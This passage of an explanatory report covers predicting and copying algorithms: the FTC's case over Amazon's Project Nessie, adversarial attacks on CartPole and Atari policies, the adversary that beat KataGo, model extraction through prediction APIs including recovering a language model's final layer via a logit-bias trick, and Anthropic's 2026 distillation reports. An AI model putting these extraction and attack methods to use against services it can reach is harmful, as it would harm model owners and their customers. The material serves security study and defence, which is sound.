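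Most of the FTC's case against Amazon is unrelated to Nessie's predictions. The FTC also accuses the company of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere, for example by removing them from the part of a product page through which nearly all sales pass.

A federal judge in Seattle let the FTC's core claims against Amazon proceed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You* describes this as the first ruling that systematically tracking and matching rivals' prices can plausibly break US antitrust law even without collusion, if the intent is anticompetitive. *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge refused in October 2026 to delay the trial, which the judge will hear without a jury in early 2027.

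It is less certain that the trial will cover Nessie. Amazon asked the court in October to drop the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November, each side was still opposing the other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). No court has yet decided whether the FTC's account of Nessie is true.

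### The legal standing of profiting from a predictable algorithm

Each of these cases alleged some wrong other than prediction. Prosecutors in Oslo objected to misleading signals and artificial prices, prosecutors in New York objected to supposed lies, and the FTC objects to higher prices for shoppers. These laws therefore give little help to an owner whose program is merely easy to predict, unless the owner can show that the other side did something else wrong.

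The two acquittals don't give modellers general permission either. The Norwegian judges found a misleading signal, and acquitted only because the majority thought the legislature hadn't meant to punish such conduct. The vote was close, and the small scale of the trading counted in the traders' favour, an argument that a large firm doing the same in widely traded shares could not rely on.

The rules have also changed since 2012. A later decision by the Norwegian regulator, Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, applies the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which specifically mentions algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The passages quoted in the decision concern orders that disrupt an exchange's systems or make genuine orders harder to identify. Neither clearly describes what Veiby and Larsen did, but the regulation also has broader provisions, and it is unclear whether the 2012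 reasoning would still protect them.

Clarke's ruling is narrow in a different way, because she considered only the charges before her. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law. She relied partly on a 2025 decision that overturned Avraham Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction. Eisenberg had manipulated a cryptocurrency market called Mango Markets and withdrawn more than $100 million, but the judge in that case also found that prosecutors hadn't proved a relevant false statement.

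Clarke distinguished the brothers' conduct from *spoofing*, in which a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. Spoofing can be fraud because regulated exchanges prohibit it, so other traders can take an order as a sign that someone really wants to trade. She described Ethereum, by contrast, as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", as quoted in Protos' *Code is Law*.

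Steptoe suggests that binding terms might have brought the case closer to spoofing. Owners could therefore use such terms alongside secrecy and better programming. A trading venue, or a company that deals with AI shopping agents, could make its users agree not to place orders they don't intend to honour. The terms would bind only people who accept them, and someone would still have to detect breaches. They would not stop a rival who watches public prices and correctly predicts the next one.

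## Control policies and Go programs attacked through their moves

The day traders who beat Timber Hill's program spotted one simple rule. A neural network that has learned its policy by trial and error seldom follows a rule that a person could spot, so modellers usually train a second network to imitate it. Researchers have done this for simulated control tasks and video games, and have used the copies to plan attacks. The attackers of a much stronger program, which plays the board game Go, used the target's own outputs instead of a copy.

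### Copies of control policies

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied policies for CartPole, a simulation in which the player keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They passively recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of the target's play. A game lasts up to 500 steps, so 5,000 steps is about ten full games. They trained a copy on this record and then let it practise in a replica of the simulation, so some of the copy's skill didn't come from the target.

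Behzadan and Hsu looked for tiny changes to the input, such as a slightly wrong pole angle, that made the copy switch actions, and then tried the same changes on the target. The table shows how many times per 500-step game the target switched too. They did not measure how often the copy and the target chose the same action.

| Algorithm that trained the target | 1,000 steps observed | 2,500 steps observed | 5,000 steps observed |
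|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 78 | 175 |
| A2C | 22 | 151 | 156 |
| PPO2 | 75 | 113 | 174 |

With 5,000 observations, the attack worked on about a third of all steps. With 1,000, it worked on between 1% and 15%.

In a second test, an attacking agent chose when to tamper with the target's input. The target lost between 478 and 491 of a possible 500 points, even when the modeller had observed only 1,000 steps. The experiment assumed that tampering always made the target take the action that the copy rated worst, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A loss of 490 points means the pole fell after about ten steps, and the attacker typically tampered with most of those steps.

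In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019), the attacker could alter the target's input and eavesdrop on some of the signals between the target and its environment, but could not practise in that environment. The targets played the Atari games Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The signals the attacker could observe determined what its model learned to predict.

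| Signals the attacker sees | What its model predicts |
|---|---|
| Screen only | The next screen |
| Screen and rewards | Total future reward |
| Screen and actions | The target's next action |

The attacker then looked for small changes to the screen that made its own model predict wrongly, and applied them to the target. Models that predicted actions worked best, doing about as well in all four games as a new agent trained in the target's own environment. Reward models generally needed larger changes. Screen-only models were usually weaker still, but in Breakout they roughly matched the action models. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictability, since each screen determines the next. Hiding the action signal therefore gives an owner little protection when the paddle's movement is visible on the screen.

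These models took much more data to train than the CartPole copies. The attacker collected 100,000 examples at a time, trained on each set 30 times in batches of 64, and continued for 2.5 million iterations. If an iteration is one batch, this is about 5.3 million observations, a thousand times as many as in the largest CartPole test.

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) worked out which algorithm had trained a target policy before copying it. They trained 50 policies with each of five common algorithms, recorded sequences of 200 actions, and trained a classifier to tell the algorithms apart. In CartPole, it was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. This figure may be too high, because sequences from the same policy could appear in both the training and test data. But the classifier still averaged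 between 72% and 80% on policies trained with different settings.

Knowing the target's algorithm made the copies much better. Chen and colleagues trained two networks against each other, one to choose actions and the other to distinguish those actions from the target's. The copies often earned as much reward as the target when they used its algorithm, but rarely when they used a different one.

Chen and colleagues claim 97% fidelity, meaning that in 97% of situations a standard measure of the difference between the copy's and the target's action probabilities was below 0.05. This doesn't mean that the copy chose the same action as the target 97% of the time. By the paper's formula, with natural logarithms, a target that pushes left half the time and a copy that pushes left 71% of the time would pass this test. The copy was still much closer to the target than a policy trained independently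 with the same algorithm. Chen and colleagues do not state how much of the target's play the copying step used.

A modeller who receives more than the target's actions has an easier task. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that trains the copy on the target's numerical score for every available action, which nobody could get by watching the target play.

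Owners have few tested defences. Behzadan and Hsu suggest having the agent choose at random among actions that would lower its performance only slightly. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding randomness, detecting unusual patterns of queries, or training with a new, secret algorithm. Neither group tested its suggestions. Relying on a secret algorithm would also go against Kerckhoffs's principle.

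### Why a good copy can fail

Chen and colleagues also copied policies that carried a *watermark*. To recognise stolen copies, the owner had trained each policy to respond in a particular way to five artificial situations that never come up in normal play. The copies did as well as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark. This helps a thief avoid detection, but a modeller who used such a copy to predict the target would be wrong about its behaviour outside normal play.

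A copy can also leave the path through its own mistakes. A driving policy that always keeps to its lane provides no examples of how to get back from the verge, so a copy that drifts onto the verge is likely to make further mistakes.

The simplest way to copy a policy is *behaviour cloning*, which means training a network to predict the target's action in each recorded situation. Suppose a game has T steps, the copy is wrong on an average fraction ε of the steps in the target's own games, and its loss is the number of steps on which it does worse than the target. If the copy recovers immediately from every mistake, its average loss is εT per game. It can lose far more if a single mistake makes it do worse than the target for the rest of the game. The table shows the average loss for ε = 0.01.

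| Assumption | 10-step game | 100-step game |
|---|---|---|
| The copy recovers after each mistake | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mistakes are equally likely at every step, and the first ruins the rest of the game | 0.5 | 37 |
| All mistakes come at the first step and ruin the whole game | 1 | 100 |

The second row follows from the chance that the copy has made no mistake after t steps, which is 0.99ᵗ. In a 100-step game, the copy makes at least one mistake 63% of the time. The last row is the classical worst case, εT². An average error of 1% over 100 steps adds up to one mistake per game, and if that mistake always comes at the first step, the copy loses all 100 steps. Making the game ten times longer makes the worst-case loss a hundred times larger.

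Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) credits this analysis to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that the bound is tight even for a problem with three states. A common remedy is to let the copy play and ask the target what it would have done in each situation the copy reaches. If single mistakes are easy to correct, the loss then grows only in proportion to T. But this requires query access to the target, which a rival may not have.

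Foster and colleagues show that even without queries, the number of games a modeller needs to watch can often grow more slowly than the classical analysis suggests, though the table's figures remain correct for a copy with a given ε. Their method is the maximum-likelihood fit described earlier, applied to whole games. It works because a copy and a deterministic target go through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, so the modeller can learn about it from the target's games alone. Only games with a disagreement add to the copy's error, each by at most T.

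If the modeller has N candidate policies that include the true one, and watches n games, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is at most

8T · ln(2N/δ) / n

With 1,000 candidates and 100-step games, about 8,500 games are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an average loss of at most one step. For 200-step games, the requirement doubles to about 17,000, whereas quadratic growth would quadruple it. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse in longer games, relative to the available reward.

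The improvement requires a deterministic target and candidate policies that use the same parameters throughout the game, as most neural networks do. If every step can have its own unrelated rule, the number of games needed again grows with T². The same can happen if the target acts at random, and then even queries don't help in the worst case.

These guarantees are of limited use to an adversary because they describe how well the copy does in the environment where the modeller recorded the target. An opponent who makes strange moves changes that environment, so a copy that is excellent in ordinary games may mispredict how the target would respond. An adversary looking for a blunder needs to predict the responses to those strange moves.

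### KataGo's answers inside the attacker's search

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program normally searches many possible continuations before moving. The researchers estimate that it plays better than any human when it searches more than about 128 continuations per move.

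An ordinary Go program assumes during its search that the opponent would play as it would itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that asked KataGo's network instead:

1. The adversary picks a possible move using its own network and the results of its search so far.
2. It gives the resulting position to KataGo's network, which returns a probability for each reply.
3. It draws a reply at random from those probabilities and plays it on an imagined board.
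4. It continues in this way until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, estimates its own chance of winning there, and uses the estimate to update its rating of the moves that led to it.
5. After about 600 passes, it makes a real move, favouring the one it has explored most.

The adversary's network started with random weights and learned from games against a fixed KataGo. At first it would have lost every game to the full program, so it trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

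This gave the adversary a perfect model of KataGo without search, but it underestimated KataGo with search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, which took much more computation. Against a KataGo that examined eight positions per move, the first adversary won 88% of games with the more accurate model and 15% with the simpler one.

That adversary got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary then passed too and won on points under the computer rules that KataGo was configured to use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until it was safe to, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

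Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a second adversary, which found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
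| Patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defence. KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The simple model of KataGo's replies was also good enough for the second adversary. In tests where KataGo searched up to 128 positions per move, the adversary did no better when it simulated KataGo's full search.

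Training this adversary took about a million games and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with about half as much computing, won 94% of games against the patched program searching 4,096 positions per move. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, and it beats KataGo only because it has learned where KataGo goes wrong.

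### What the attacker needed to see

KataGo's weights are public, but the attack used only the network's outputs, so an owner who let customers run a sealed copy would be just as exposed. This access gives a modeller far more than watching games would. A spectator sees only the move KataGo plays in each position that comes up, while Wang and colleagues could query any position, including ones no sensible opponent would create, and get the probability of every reply. They could do this in private as often as they liked, and KataGo stayed the same throughout. They could also practise on earlier versions of KataGo, which a company could easily keep to itself.

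Without the network's outputs, the modeller would first have to train its own predictor of KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues considered this but expected it to need a great many samples. They mention that an attack of this kind on simpler control policies used tens of millions of steps, and they thought Go would need even more. Keeping the outputs private would therefore have increased the number of samples the attack needed, although it is hard to say by how much.

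An attacker can practise on a different program instead of the target. When the second adversary played two other strong Go programs without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. These win rates are low, but human amateurs can beat this adversary, so any wins against such strong programs suggest that they share KataGo's weakness.

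People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to trap rings of stones without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move, and other players have used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A human can adjust when a program replies unexpectedly, so knowing roughly where such programs blunder was more useful than predicting one of them exactly.

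Neither Pelrine nor the adversary used the other programs' weights or outputs, or needed many games against them. Nobody had to model those programs beyond guessing that they would make the same mistake. Keeping everything about a Go program secret may therefore not protect it if a public program has the same weakness.

### Repairs to KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from ring-attack positions. This gradually stopped the existing adversary from winning. The adversary lost all 50 games against a network released in May 2023, even though that network searched only 32 positions per move.

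Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 processor-days. After this training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network searching 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games against it searching 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

The repair taught KataGo to handle the version of the attack its developers knew, but did not fix the weakness in general. The adversary did need more compute for each gain in its win rate than it had against the older networks. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. These win rates are for networks from 2022 and 2023, and later versions of KataGo may hold up better or worse.

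## Models reconstructed through prediction APIs

The researchers who attacked KataGo could give its network any position and get the probability of every possible next move. Many companies sell similar access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send inputs and receive the model's outputs, usually for a small fee per query. The customer never sees the weights but can choose the inputs.

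### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a bank offers access to a loan-screening model with two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The model is a *logistic regression*, which computes a weighted sum s and converts it into a probability of approval:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The bank keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret, but a modeller who receives the exact value of p can calculate s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the three unknowns, so three answers are enough to solve for them.

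| Income | Debt | Score returned | s | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4 |

The solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 and b = −1. If the bank approves anyone with a score above one half, it approves when 2x₁ − 3x₂ is greater than 1. The modeller now knows that the bank will refuse an applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000, but would approve the same applicant if the debts were below about $16,700.

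A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant b, so reconstructing it takes d + 1 queries, none of whose answers can be worked out from the others. If the modeller had asked about (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), it would have learned b and the sum of the two weights, but not each weight. A linear model that returns s directly is even easier to reconstruct, because there is no conversion to reverse.

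Because the modeller knows the form of the model, the solution is correct for every input, including those no customer has ever sent.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on a range of public data sets by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training.

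They also attacked two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
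| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on every test input. The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. Copying the digits model took 650 queries because it has ten classes with 65 parameters each. To copy the income model, the modeller also had to work out how Amazon divided numerical inputs into ranges.

Decision trees need a different method because there are no equations to solve. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether debt is above 2, and ends at a leaf with a label and a confidence score. The score often identifies the leaf. The modeller changes one input at a time and, when the score changes, finds the threshold with the same halving search that the airport guard used. BigML also accepted queries with some inputs left blank, and its answers showed which test came next. This let the modeller reconstruct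 the tree from the top down, which reduced the number of queries for a tree with 318 leaves from 101,057 to 29,609.

The equations for a small neural network with 2,225 parameters can't be solved directly, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy to fit the target's scores. After 11,125 queries, the copy matched the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

### When the service returns only labels

An API can return only the decision to make its model harder to copy, but a modeller can still learn to predict the decisions with more queries. In the loan example, each answer then shows only which side of the boundary an applicant is on. The modeller can hold debt at 0 and search for the income at which the bank starts to approve, which is 0.5. With debt at 1, that income is 2. These two points determine the whole boundary. If incomes range from 0 to 10, finding each point to within 0.001 takes 14 halvings,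 so the modeller needs about 30 queries instead of three. It can't recover the scores, because doubling both weights and the constant leaves every decision unchanged.

In the experiments, searches of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average for two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues needed fewer queries when they trained a rough copy, queried the target on the inputs the copy classified with the least confidence, and retrained the copy on the results. This method took 827 queries on average to reach over 99% agreement with the target. Models with more than two classes needed about 100 times as many queries as solving equations. For the digits model that meant 65,000 queries, which would have cost only $6.50 at Amazon's price.

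Small neural networks were harder. An average of 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test inputs and 98.2% on random ones.

### A formal definition

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, gave extraction a formal definition. The owner has a secret model f\* from a publicly known class F, such as all logistic regressions with d inputs. The modeller sends at most q queries and then produces a copy f̂. Some function Err, chosen in advance, measures how far f̂ is from f\*. The modeller has an *ε-extraction attack* of complexity q and confidence γ if

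Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f\* in F

If a linear model returns exact values, solving equations achieves ε = 0 and γ = 1 with q = d + 1 interactions.

Model extraction closely resembles *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples it wants someone to label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any active learner that can make up its own examples can also serve as an extraction attack with the same number of queries. Angluin's membership queries are an early case of such learning. Research on training models with fewer labels therefore also makes models easier to copy.

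Choosing the examples can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. To learn a straight boundary in d dimensions with error ε, it needs a number of random examples roughly proportional to d/ε, but only roughly d · log(1/ε) if it chooses them itself. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the first number by 100 and only doubles the second.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind on a two-class model with 64 inputs that returned only labels. It found the direction of the boundary between the classes to within 0.0001 after 900 queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's price. For kernel support vector machines, whose boundaries can curve, their method needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method.

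Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the choice of Err. The model "always cooperates" is an excellent copy of the automaton with a secret opening if Err is the rate of disagreement on random inputs, but a failure if Err is the largest disagreement on any input.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact equivalence

A copy can agree with its target mainly because both are good at the same task. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained the copy on 1.3 million public images labelled with the target's outputs, and a second network of the same design on the same images with their public labels. In the figures below, each model gets five guesses per image.

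| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels, no queries | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| Target's answers, 1.3 million queries | 94.26% | 96.24% |

The queries raised fidelity by only about one percentage point, so a modeller who reports 96% fidelity here has learned much less about this target than a reader might assume from that figure.

A better test is how many of the target's mistakes the copy repeats. The published figures put limits on this for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The target was right on 95.75% of test images. After 4,000 queries, and with the help of images it had no labels for, the best copy had an accuracy of 93.29% and a fidelity of 93.99%. Let c be the share of images on which the copy repeats the target's mistake, and e the share on which the target is wrong and the copy is right. Images that both get right count equally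 towards fidelity and accuracy, so

c − e = fidelity − accuracy = 0.70 percentage points

The target is wrong on 4.25% of images, so c + e can't be more than 4.25 points, which puts c between 0.70 and about 2.48 points. Although the copy agrees with the target on 94% of images, it repeats only 16% to 58% of the target's mistakes. These limits are approximate because the published figures summarise several runs. An adversary using the copy to find errors to exploit in the target would miss at least two fifths of them.

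To match the target on every input, a modeller has to recover the weights themselves, or an equivalent set. Jagielski and colleagues describe a method for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units:

1. Move in a straight line through the space of inputs and watch the output. It changes at a constant rate until some hidden unit switches on or off, which puts a bend in the graph.
2. Measure how the output responds to each input on either side of the bend. The difference gives that unit's incoming weights, up to a scale factor and a sign.
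3. Repeat this for every unit, then use the results together to settle the signs.
4. With the first layer known, solve linear equations for the second.

The modeller can choose the scale factors freely, because they don't affect the network's behaviour. The method needs scores with 64-bit precision and a network with more inputs than hidden units. It avoids the main weakness of trained copies, which agree with the target much less often on unusual inputs. But confirming success can be hard. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even with the weights of both.

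### One layer of a production language model

Large language models have far too many layers for this method, but linear algebra can still reveal part of one. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, called its hidden state, and h is the model's *hidden width*. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get one score, or *logit*, for each of the l tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next:

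logits = W · (hidden state)

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that a model's hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary size, l. The l logits can therefore vary in only h independent ways.

In a model with three possible tokens and a hidden width of 1, W might be the column (2, −1, 3). A prompt with hidden state 1 would then give logits of (2, −1, 3), and one with hidden state 2.5 would give (5, −2.5, 7.5). The logits for every prompt lie on one line in three-dimensional space, so anyone who plots a few of them can conclude that the hidden width is 1. The direction of the line gives W up to a scale factor, since a column (4, −2, 6) with hidden states half as large would produce the same logits.

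If the hidden width h is 1,024, the logit vectors span a 1,024-dimensional subspace. The modeller sends somewhat more than 1,024 different prompts and stacks the resulting vectors in a table. Once the table contains 1,024 independent vectors, every further one is a linear combination of them, apart from rounding errors. The number of independent vectors is therefore the hidden width, and the subspace they span determines W up to an unknown h × h matrix, which plays the same role as the scale factor.

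Commercial services did not return every logit, but some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's logit. The modeller could add a large bias to push any token into the returned list, then subtract the bias to recover the token's original logit relative to the others.

The attack recovered all of W for OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20, and revealed their hidden widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the researchers estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. All three models are now several generations old.

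This information about the secret internals was precise, but it is not enough to predict the models' answers, because the earlier layers, which compute the hidden state, remain unknown. Someone who has W can work out which combinations of scores the model could produce, but not which one a given prompt will lead to. In the three-token example, the modeller knows the line but not where on it the next answer will fall.

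### What a copy is worth

A surrogate can be useful without matching its target exactly. Tramèr and colleagues describe concurrent work by Papernot and others in which substitute networks agreed with their targets on only about 80% of inputs. That was enough for attacks like those on the CartPole and Atari agents, because small input changes that fooled the substitute were likely to fool the target too.

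A surrogate can also save queries. An earlier attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with about 41,000 queries, then ran the attack on the copy, where they could make unlimited queries.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that stealing a model often has limited economic benefit, because a thief who already has suitable data may gain little except labels, which may be cheaper elsewhere. In the paper's tests, copies trained on the target's answers did about as well as copies trained on the same images with the correct labels. Using the target's full probabilities made almost no difference. A CIFAR-10 copy trained on half of the target's training images reached 92.09% accuracy,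 compared with 95.54% for the target.

An attacker with no suitable data can generate inputs, but needs far more of them. One such method uses 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling the whole data set commercially costs about $2,000 to $2,400, so the attack saves money only if each query costs less than about $0.00012. An attacker who has 5% of the data and needs only 3,000 labels would break even at about 80 cents per label.

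Shafran and colleagues make a good argument about theft, but it applies much less to prediction. They measured accuracy and deliberately excluded high-fidelity attacks, which try to copy the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Labelling companies don't sell lists of those mistakes, so a rival who wants to know which bad loans a bank will approve has to query the bank's model or observe its decisions.

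### How many queries owners allow

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry and compares their answers with the number of queries used in 40 papers on model stealing.

| Number of queries | Papers that used this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
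| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% of practitioners gave no answer. Most of the papers, 25 of 40, used between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too much access. However, an attack that works with a few hundred queries also works on a service with no limit, and about 29% of practitioners allowed at least 100 queries. A limit just below 100 wouldn't protect a small logistic regression, since reconstructing one took an average of 41 queries in the 2016 experiments.

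In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but could not choose its inputs. Grosse and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied extraction by this kind of passive observation.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Rounding the scores is easy, but it gives little protection unless it is coarse. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to attacks on multiclass logistic regressions. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks using labels alone. Rounding to three or four places protected some of the decision trees much more, because different leaves then had the same score.

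In the loan example, rounding to two places turns the scores into 0.27, 0.73 and 0.02. The modeller would then estimate that the applicant earning $30,000 can have debts of up to about $17,200, instead of $16,700. More queries would reduce this error. Rounding would also remove information that the bank's honest customers may need. Risks of 1.8% and 2.2% would both appear as 2%, and the difference matters to a lender with thousands of loans.

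*Withholding information* altogether also hurts some honest developers, who use log-probabilities to check how confident a language model is and biases to stop it from using certain words. A provider can block the easiest way to recover the last layer by removing either feature or stopping users from combining them.

*Random noise* hurts customers more than attackers. If a service gives the wrong label with a fixed probability below one half, independently each time, an attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a more efficient algorithm on their 64-input model with 40% of the labels wrong. It needed 36,546 queries, compared with 900 without noise, which raised the cost from 9 cents to $3.65. The attacker pays this once, but honest customers get wrong labels 40% of the time for as long as the defence is in place.

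A subtler version answers each query with a slightly different model, drawn from a collection of accurate ones. Clear cases nearly always get the same answer, but the answers for cases near the boundary can vary. This defeated the active-learning algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried, but a simpler method that learned from passively chosen examples still worked. The drawback is that two borderline customers with identical finances could get different decisions from the bank.

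An owner can also give *misleading answers* to inputs unlike those the model was built for. Shafran and colleagues tried this to see how much attackers depended on such inputs. The misleading answers reduced the accuracy of most copies made with little genuine data, and made some of them worse than copies trained without the extra queries. But the owner has to guess which inputs are genuine, and will sometimes mislead honest customers with unusual cases.

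*Rate limits* work best when a model has many parameters and each customer needs few answers. They work badly when honest customers send many queries. A lender that screens 1,000 applications a day sends more queries in two days than either of the Amazon attacks used. An attacker can also spread its queries over many accounts, and companies that distil language models on a large scale have reason to do so.

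*Query monitoring* means looking for accounts whose queries resemble an attack, such as long runs of inputs close to a decision boundary. It is least useful against attackers who send ordinary data, as Jagielski and colleagues did with their public images. It also requires the owner to inspect customers' queries, which may be confidential. False alarms can easily outnumber attackers. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a monitor that flags 99% of attackers and 1% of honest customers will flag about 100 honest customers for every attacker it catches.

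## Distillation of Claude and other language models

People who copy a language model by querying it usually want a good model of their own rather than a way to predict the original. AI companies often train a small model, the *student*, on the answers of a larger one, the *teacher*, which is uncontroversial when the same company owns both. In 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused several Chinese companies of training students on Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, one of the companies sent Claude over 150 million queries in three months, compared with the 20 million that one method needed to copy a small image classifier.

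If an agent's behaviour is enough to predict it, so many queries should have produced student models that predict Claude very well. Whether they did depends on how many of a teacher model's choices a student model learns along with its skill.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's response, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several much larger campaigns.

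| Company | Period | Exchanges (more than) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
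| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |

In July, DeepSeek sent more exchanges every five hours than Anthropic's February report had attributed to it in total. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and peaked at nearly 3 million. Some of the apparent growth may come from Anthropic detecting a larger share of the exchanges.

The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and working through long tasks. They especially wanted its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used such transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models.

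The counts overstate how much anyone copied Claude's behaviour, because they include other kinds of work. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems that train its models. SenseTime doesn't appear in the table, although Anthropic says the company trained on records it had bought of other people's exchanges with Claude. This is passive observation, so Anthropic could not have counted it as SenseTime's traffic.

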